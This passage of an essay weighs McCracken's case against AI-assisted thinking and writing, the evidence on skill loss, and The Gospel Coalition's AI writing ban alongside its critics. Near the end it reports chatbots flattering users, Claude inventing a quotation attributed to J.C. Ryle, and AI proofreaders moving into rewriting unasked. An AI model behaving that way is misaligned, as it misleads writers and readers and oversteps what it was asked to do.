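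The researchers suggest how the harm might build up. Instant answers could change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and they ask for help again. That would support McCracken's suspicion that small uses lead to larger ones, but the researchers haven't yet followed anyone long enough to find out.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3 per cent among high school students, with no change found among fifth-graders. The gap in time did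 not appear in supervised placement tests.

They then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems had fallen by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a fall of that size would take a group from 80 correct answers in 100 to 75. The true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, as we would expect if students were pasting in the questions.

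This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond short experiments. But Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see which students used AI or which model they used. They also compared students in different years, so their results suggest that newer students learned less, but don't show that anyone lost a skill.

The closest evidence of real atrophy is a study of colonoscopies at several hospitals, cited in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the hospitals introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. These doctors already had the skill, as McCracken's comparison with a muscle requires. But the study wasn't randomised, something else may have changed in the meantime, and the software was not a chatbot. The same paper mentions a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues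 that found no later loss of skill after AI help, and it warns that the brief experiments in mathematics, reading and programming don't by themselves establish a lasting loss.

Good evidence supports McCracken's advice that students not ask AI for answers while they are learning, but his prediction that a whole society will lose the ability to think goes far beyond what anyone has measured.

### Who decides which friction matters

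McCracken doesn't say who should judge which friction is formative. Graham faced a similar question in another episode of The Gospel Coalition's podcast. He used the writer Andy Crouch's distinction between toil, which came from humanity's fall into sin, and labour, which God made people to do. He would generally give only the toil to AI. When Watkin asked which was which in an average day, Graham answered "I know it when I see it", quoting a Supreme Court justice on pornography.

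Jeffrey Bilbro made much the same distinction, between productive and frustrating struggle, in Plough's *What Problem Does ChatGPT Solve?* (2023), but admitted that it is blurry. Practising scales is tedious, yet no musician can do without it. Even washing dishes and picking rocks out of a field have shaped him, though he is grateful for machines that do both. He also thinks people can't see most of what they are giving up when they choose.

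That is a serious problem for any test users apply to themselves, because they also want the work finished. They may also misread their own progress. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

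Another difficulty is that McCracken, a writer, keeps nearly every part of writing for humans, while the jobs he would hand to a machine mostly belong to other people's trades. A young sound engineer trains her ear by mixing songs, and a trainee lawyer learns what to look for by reading long contracts. Even chasing cross-references may teach a first-year seminary student a great deal, but a pastor of sixty very little. Whether to hand over a task depends on the person as well as the task, and for a beginner the best judge is probably someone who has already done the work.

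Experienced people can disagree too. An advice columnist for The Gospel Coalition writes that he used to spend an hour or more coming up with four or five small-group discussion questions about a sermon. Now he gives ChatGPT the sermon and asks for 30 or 40, and at least half a dozen are better than what he would have thought of. He considers this a simple task. Someone else might say that an hour spent thinking about a sermon is friction a Christian should keep.

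A pastor who has finished his sermon might ask ChatGPT for the ten best objections to it. McCracken's test seems to allow this, because the pastor has already wrestled with the text and the objections add friction by giving him more to think through.

But Megan Hill, TGC's managing editor, describes a drawback in an email that McCracken quotes in his Gospel Coalition article. She agrees that writers need someone to find "holes" in their logic. But she thinks a writer who uses AI for this loses something, even if the AI wrote none of the piece, because he avoids the sometimes painful experience of hearing criticism from a person. The pastor would also get less practice at finding the holes himself.

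Whether the chatbot helps therefore depends on what he would have done otherwise. It has removed some valuable friction if he would have shown the sermon to an elder, but it has probably helped if it is late on Saturday and nobody else would have seen it. The experiments offer some support for allowing it, since students who got hints did no worse than those who worked alone. He could write down his own objections first, then ask ChatGPT, and still show the sermon to someone who knows what people in the congregation are going through, such as a couple who have just lost a child.

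### Slowness, boredom and daydreaming

McCracken's practical advice is mostly to leave time empty. In the Logos article, he tells readers to slow down, read more poetry, and spend time outdoors and with other people in person. He worries that fast answers will train people to think faster than is good for them. He also quotes Paul's advice to live quietly and work with one's hands.

McCracken told The Gospel Coalition that he tries to spend the first half-hour of each day without devices, reading the Bible or praying, and that he goes for walks without his phone. He advised listeners not to fill every spare moment with podcasts, even good ones, including the one they were listening to. He defends boredom because it leaves room for ideas and chance encounters. His favourite film director, Terrence Malick, lets actors improvise and will send the crew to film a passing thunderstorm. Malick was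 still editing a film about Jesus seven years after shooting it.

Of his inefficient habits, McCracken most wants to keep daydreaming on a park bench, which is how some of his best ideas for articles and books began. He also cites research on the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is more active when people aren't concentrating on a task, and says scientists increasingly think it matters for mental health. That is plausible, but the same network is active when people brood over their troubles, so an empty half-hour won't do everyone good. None of the experiments on AI tested these habits, but people can easily try walking without a phone for a few weeks to see whether it helps them think.

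## The Gospel Coalition's ban on AI writing and its critics

McCracken lets most people judge for themselves which work to give to AI, but in August 2026 he announced rules that take that choice away from people who write for TGC. The rules appeared in his article *Our Line in the Sand on AI*. Sharper Iron's *Our Line in the Sand on AI* (2026), a notice on the Christian discussion site, quoted the article's main promise on 6 August, that TGC wants readers to trust that people wrote, edited and assessed everything it publishes.

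The rules require each article to be its author's original work. Writers for The Gospel Coalition should not use AI for:

- coming up with ideas
- research beyond a basic fact search
- organising material
- writing
- editing beyond a basic spelling check

In a list of questions and answers, TGC says writers may use AI to look for a particular fact or source, but they must verify what it finds. They may not ask it to sharpen a thesis or outline an argument, because TGC thinks writers arrive at something worth saying by doing this hard work themselves. TGC also warns writers about programs such as Grammarly, which change their language as well as catch errors. For more help, it suggests asking a well-read friend, another writer or an English teacher from church.

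If editors suspect or confirm that AI produced any part of a submission, TGC will not publish it. The editorial director then consults the editor in chief and decides whether the writer may submit again. They can also remove an article from the website if its author hid AI's part in it.

Editors can therefore reject a piece on suspicion alone, and the rules include no way for an innocent writer to contest the decision. McCracken says his editors don't want "suspiciously pithy one-liners" or vague examples, but both were common in sermons long before ChatGPT.

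TGC had already dealt with one clear case of AI writing. Its editor in chief, Collin Hansen, described the case to pastors in Nashville in a talk that TGC published. TGC had commissioned an important article about AI, and after the first round of edits its editors noticed six or seven hallmarks of machine writing. The author admitted that he had written it "with" an AI prompt and saw nothing wrong with that. TGC dropped him. His admission settled the matter, but a writer who denied using AI would be much harder to judge.

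Christianity Today (2026) had published a similar policy on 9 April, after a report that AI had substantially produced a *New York Times* article. The author said she hadn't pasted in any AI text, though she had used at least five AI programs for tasks such as keeping a paragraph on topic. Christianity Today bars its writers from using AI to pitch, outline, argue or phrase anything, and bans Grammarly outright. It allows AI searches and transcribing interviews or dictated ideas, which TGC's rules don't mention. It will cancel a commission if it believes a writer has broken the policy, but admits that AI detectors make mistakes and promises to assume the best of its writers.

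### Why McCracken wants people to do the writing

McCracken's first reason is theological. He calls writing a labour of love that often involves suffering and, for Christians, an act of worship. Since AI can't love, suffer or worship, he concludes that its output isn't writing.

As with wisdom, McCracken's argument depends mostly on his definition of writing. A man who resents every minute he spends on an instruction manual is still writing. But McCracken doesn't need the definition to justify the ban. TGC can decide that it exists to publish work that people offer to God and to each other, which would make a machine's text unsuitable however good it was. McCracken says he will never be interested in AI writing, whatever its quality. It is odd, then, that he also calls it "soulless slop", since he told Watkin that AI can already match or beat work that takes him days.

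His second reason is fellowship. Showing a draft to a friend takes time and makes the writer vulnerable, but McCracken wants TGC's authors to care enough to do it anyway. He includes readers in this community, and wants them to know that an article comes from a named brother or sister in Christ whom they might one day meet at a conference.

He grants that AI writers would be less risky in one respect, because they would never renounce their faith or commit a grave sin. But he thinks human writers are relatable precisely because they could do those things. This is persuasive, because someone who took comfort from an article about doubt would have good reason to feel cheated on learning that its writer had never doubted, even if every sentence in it was true.

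McCracken also appeals to the incarnation, the Christian belief that God became human in Jesus. Because God took on flesh instead of revealing himself as data, McCracken thinks that simulations without bodies don't resonate with people. But articles don't have bodies either, and Paul wrote to the Christians in Rome before he had visited them, so the argument works better as a case for having a person behind the words. TGC is trying to make its writers easier to notice with audio versions they read themselves, a section for regular columnists and more video.

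He expects this to prove worthwhile because he thinks human writing will become more valuable as machine text becomes cheap and plentiful. He asks whether anyone would want to listen to two AI hosts chatting in the style of Joe Rogan's podcast. A *Harvard Business Review* ranking that Hansen cited in his Nashville talk gives a reason for doubt. It listed therapy and companionship as the most common use of AI in both 2025 and 2026. McCracken calls AI companions a deadly deception, but they could hardly deceive so many people unless disembodied simulations resonated with them.

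The last reason is literacy. Protestants in particular expect ordinary believers to read the Bible for themselves, so McCracken thinks the decline in reading he predicts would be a crisis for Christians. He quotes Hansen's introduction to *The AI Apocalypse*, then forthcoming from TGC. Hansen recalls the woman in *Fahrenheit 451* who stays with her books as her house burns, and writes, "Literacy is the house I'll burn down in." This is a strong argument for making schoolchildren write their own essays, but it has much less to do with whether a practised author may ask a program to look for mistakes.

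McCracken does not oppose AI in general. He got a baby-food schedule from Claude and finds AI helpful for restaurant tips, though he adds that asking a knowledgeable friend might be more rewarding. Some TGC staff also use AI in their work.

### Whether his view hardened

In his article for Logos, McCracken told pastors and seminary students to think of AI as a digital research assistant. He recommended it for "grunt work" but reserved moral evaluation and argument for people. TGC's bans on AI-generated ideas, outlines and drafts follow from that division.

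Suppose a pastor preaching on God as a shepherd asks AI to trace the image through the Bible. The Logos article recommends this, as long as he also knows the texts himself. But if he later turns the sermon into an article for TGC, the same research seems to break the ban on AI research, because it goes well beyond searching for a fact.

This is partly because the rules cover a different activity. The Logos article advises people who will use their own judgement, while TGC is making a promise to its readers about work by many writers, whom it can't watch as they write. TGC's editorial team also wrote the rules together, so the rules may not match McCracken's opinion in every detail.

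But this doesn't explain everything. McCracken regards writing as worship, and preaching is surely worship too, so it is hard to see why a pastor should have more freedom with a sermon than with an article. His tone has also changed. He said in the Logos article that AI could be "a wonderful tool", but by August 2026 he didn't want its "tentacles" on anything TGC published. He seems to have become stricter about AI in writing but more relaxed about it elsewhere, since he now uses it regularly. He doesn't withdraw his earlier advice to pastors in the August article.

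### Writers who have no editor

The best reply came from Tim Challies, a Canadian pastor and blogger. His *TGC, AI, and the Democratization of Competence* starts with how books and magazines have always been made. Editors shape an author's ideas, outline and sentences, and research assistants sometimes find and check the facts. The book still carries the author's name, and nobody thinks this is dishonest.

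Large institutions can pay for editors, but most individuals can't. Challies compares AI with the blogs of the early 2000s, which let people publish without first persuading an editor. AI may now give everyone an editor. If an institution sacked its editors and used ChatGPT, it would be replacing people. But Challies says that for a writer working alone, AI replaces "the lack of an editor".

He finds TGC's advice to ask a friend impractical, especially for people who write a lot or live where literacy is poor. Challies posts almost every day, and few English teachers would agree to review drafts that often. DeLashmutt (2026) made a related point in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, which Religion News Service published in July, before TGC announced its rules. He thinks Western fears about AI are justified, but that for institutions with fewer inherited resources, resistance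 "can also be a luxury". A pastor writing in his third language may need help with grammar long before an editor agrees to read his work.

TGC has a partial answer. Its rules bind only people who write for TGC, and they get an editor. TGC also says it wants to see their writing "warts and all", so the pastor's grammar shouldn't count against him. This defends the policy, but McCracken's arguments apply well beyond TGC's contributors. If using AI as an editor removes the community that writing needs, it does so for a lone blogger too, who has no TGC editor to turn to.

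Challies sorts the possible views into four positions:

| Position | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| AI writes all or nearly all of an article that appears under a person's name | The author TGC dropped, it seems |
| AI does what an editor or research assistant could do | Aaron Renn and John Samson, with Challies leaning this way |
| AI does only what older tools already did, such as spelling checks and basic searches | The Gospel Coalition and Christianity Today |
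| No AI at all | Nobody Challies names |

Renn, an American writer on religion and culture, fits the second position well. In *How I'm Using AI*, he says he doesn't use AI for "any actual writing". He uses Claude to find examples, give feedback on his ideas and flag possible errors. When a pastor says something that sounds like a modern invention, Renn likes to ask AI whether any major Christian figure taught it before 1900. TGC's rules would probably forbid a contributor from doing this for an article, since it means asking AI for a survey of the history rather than a single fact.

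His limits on AI use aren't entirely clear-cut, because Grok suggests his headlines and writes his YouTube video descriptions. A synthetic voice also reads his posts aloud, whereas TGC wants readers to hear the author.

Samson, a pastor in Arizona, goes further than Renn. He wrote Effectual Grace's *A Pastor's Personal Statement on Using AI Tools* in November 2025 for himself and his fellow elders, who approved it, and he published it in August 2026. He says he writes the content and structures the arguments, but that AI may help him structure an article, tighten his material and find other ways to phrase a point. He checks everything and keeps no sentence he wouldn't be willing to preach.

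Samson is being open, and his readers can decide what they think. His statement establishes that he takes responsibility for the words, but he could do that without having written them, as a president does with a speech that someone else drafted.

### One paragraph about prayer

The main disagreement is over whether it matters that a person, and not a program, improves an author's words. It helps to try this on a single paragraph. Imagine a pastor with no editor who drafts this for his blog:

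"When my mother had cancer, our whole church prayed for her every night for six months. We refused to give up, and God healed her."

He asks a chatbot to criticise it. The chatbot points out that readers whose mothers died may conclude that they gave up too soon. The pastor is embarrassed and writes a new version:

"Our church prayed for my mother every night for six months, and she recovered. We prayed just as hard for Mr Ellis, and we buried him in March."

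Renn and Challies would allow this, but TGC and Christianity Today would both forbid it, even though it keeps most of what McCracken wants. A person wrote every word, and he had to remember a funeral and admit that his first draft was glib. The writer did lose the chance to spot the problem himself or hear about it from a friend. A friend from church might also have told him to ring Mrs Ellis before posting the piece, advice no chatbot would have given. If he had no such friend, though, his choice was between the chatbot and the glib draft.

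Now suppose the chatbot offers a replacement that says God healed the pastor's mother but sometimes answers prayer in ways nobody understands. The pastor believes this and would happily preach it, so it passes Samson's test. But the replacement leaves out Mr Ellis, and the pastor never had to think about him. McCracken's objection is far stronger here, because the program has done the part of the work that made the paragraph worth reading.

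A human editor might have suggested the same bland sentence, and nobody would say the pastor had deceived anyone by accepting it. Nadya Williams, who directs a creative writing programme, thinks AI is different. In Christianity Today's *To Write Well Is Human* (2026), she argues that AI help misleads readers even when the writer discloses it, because it implies he could have produced those insights himself. But this objection applies equally to a good human editor. Her better argument is that AI is a terrible teacher, since it can write endless essays for people without giving them any lasting skill. That seems true of the replacement sentence, but the pastor who rewrote the paragraph himself may well remember the bereaved next time.

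So it matters whether the program only finds problems or also fixes them. Some writers deliberately use it only to find them. A writer at Techdirt, a technology news site, finishes his piece before asking an AI to review it, and has told the program to challenge his facts and assumptions but not to rewrite his work.

McCracken says that in his experience AI editing tends to turn into rewriting. In *Wise and Helpful Ways for Christians To Experiment With AI*, Challies says he has to stop his AI proofreader before it offers to rewrite his work. He also warns that chatbots flatter their users, and reports that Claude once invented a quotation from the Victorian bishop J.C. Ryle and attributed it to a real book. A simple ban spares writers these problems and is easier to follow than a rule about using AI thoughtfully.

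The ban on using AI to critique a draft is harder to enforce, however. Challies reports that Anthropic has begun to watermark text that Claude generates. He explains that a watermark can reveal a sentence the writer copied, but not a suggestion he put into his own words. TGC might therefore catch the pastor who accepted the AI's replacement, but it would have almost no chance of catching the one who rewrote the paragraph himself, so in practice the ban relies on writers' honesty.

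Challies is still undecided. He wants the words to come from a person, but he isn't convinced that who or what edits them matters nearly as much. He expects that about half of Christians will turn out to have been too permissive and the other half too strict.

### The reactions and what followed

A week after the announcement, Hansen wrote in a follow-up article for The Gospel Coalition that some people hated the policy, especially on X, and others loved it, especially on Instagram. He said some of his wisest friends and closest collaborators thought it went too far on research and editing. Critics guaranteed that TGC would change it within two years, and several pointed out that TGC depends on AI for its technical services.

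Hansen defended the policy but accepted that Christians won't all agree on which uses of AI are acceptable. He told the pastors in Nashville that he uses AI almost daily, for tasks such as planning meals and trips, and that he had lost a whole day because of Claude's wrong advice about a toilet.

His main argument concerns a 15-year-old whose classmates all use AI for their essays. The school can't enforce its rules and the parents don't mind, so an honest pupil would have to accept lower marks. Hansen compares this with baseball in the 1990s. The first players to take steroids gained an advantage, but it disappeared once 200 were taking them, and even clean players felt they had to take them too. The pressure then spread to high schools.

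The comparison suits schools well, because pupils compete for marks and the essay exists to train them, but it fits the pastor's blog poorly. His readers aren't ranking him against other pastors, and they benefit if every blog about prayer becomes a little kinder to the bereaved.

Hansen also objects that companies trained their models on the work of pastors, teachers and professors without asking or paying them. That is a serious complaint, but it applies equally to other uses of AI, such as asking Claude about baby food.

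On 16 September, WORLD's *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit* (2026) brought TGC's funding into the discussion. The grant doesn't affect the merit of McCracken's arguments, but it may make critics less willing to accept that TGC adopted the policy on principle alone.

Other publications have since addressed AI writing. Catholic Culture's *Pledge Against AI Catholic Content and Text (PAACCT)* attracted Catholic institutions, writers and media producers. In *Why I Didn’t Sign the Pledge Against AI Catholic Content*, Sammons (2026) explained on 8 October that *Crisis Magazine* agreed with many of the pledge's sentiments but would not sign it. A day later, in *The American Conservative’s AI Writing Policy*, Mills and Russo (2026) presented their magazine's rules as a way to keep its readers' trust.

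*The New Atlantis*, a journal about science and technology, has gone further than TGC. According to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026), published on 4 December by a company that sells AI creative tools, the journal forbids even AI grammar corrections. Unsolicited submissions had risen from fewer than ten a month before ChatGPT to 83 in July 2026. Its editors will now presume that any text that reads like AI writing is AI writing unless the writer proves otherwise.
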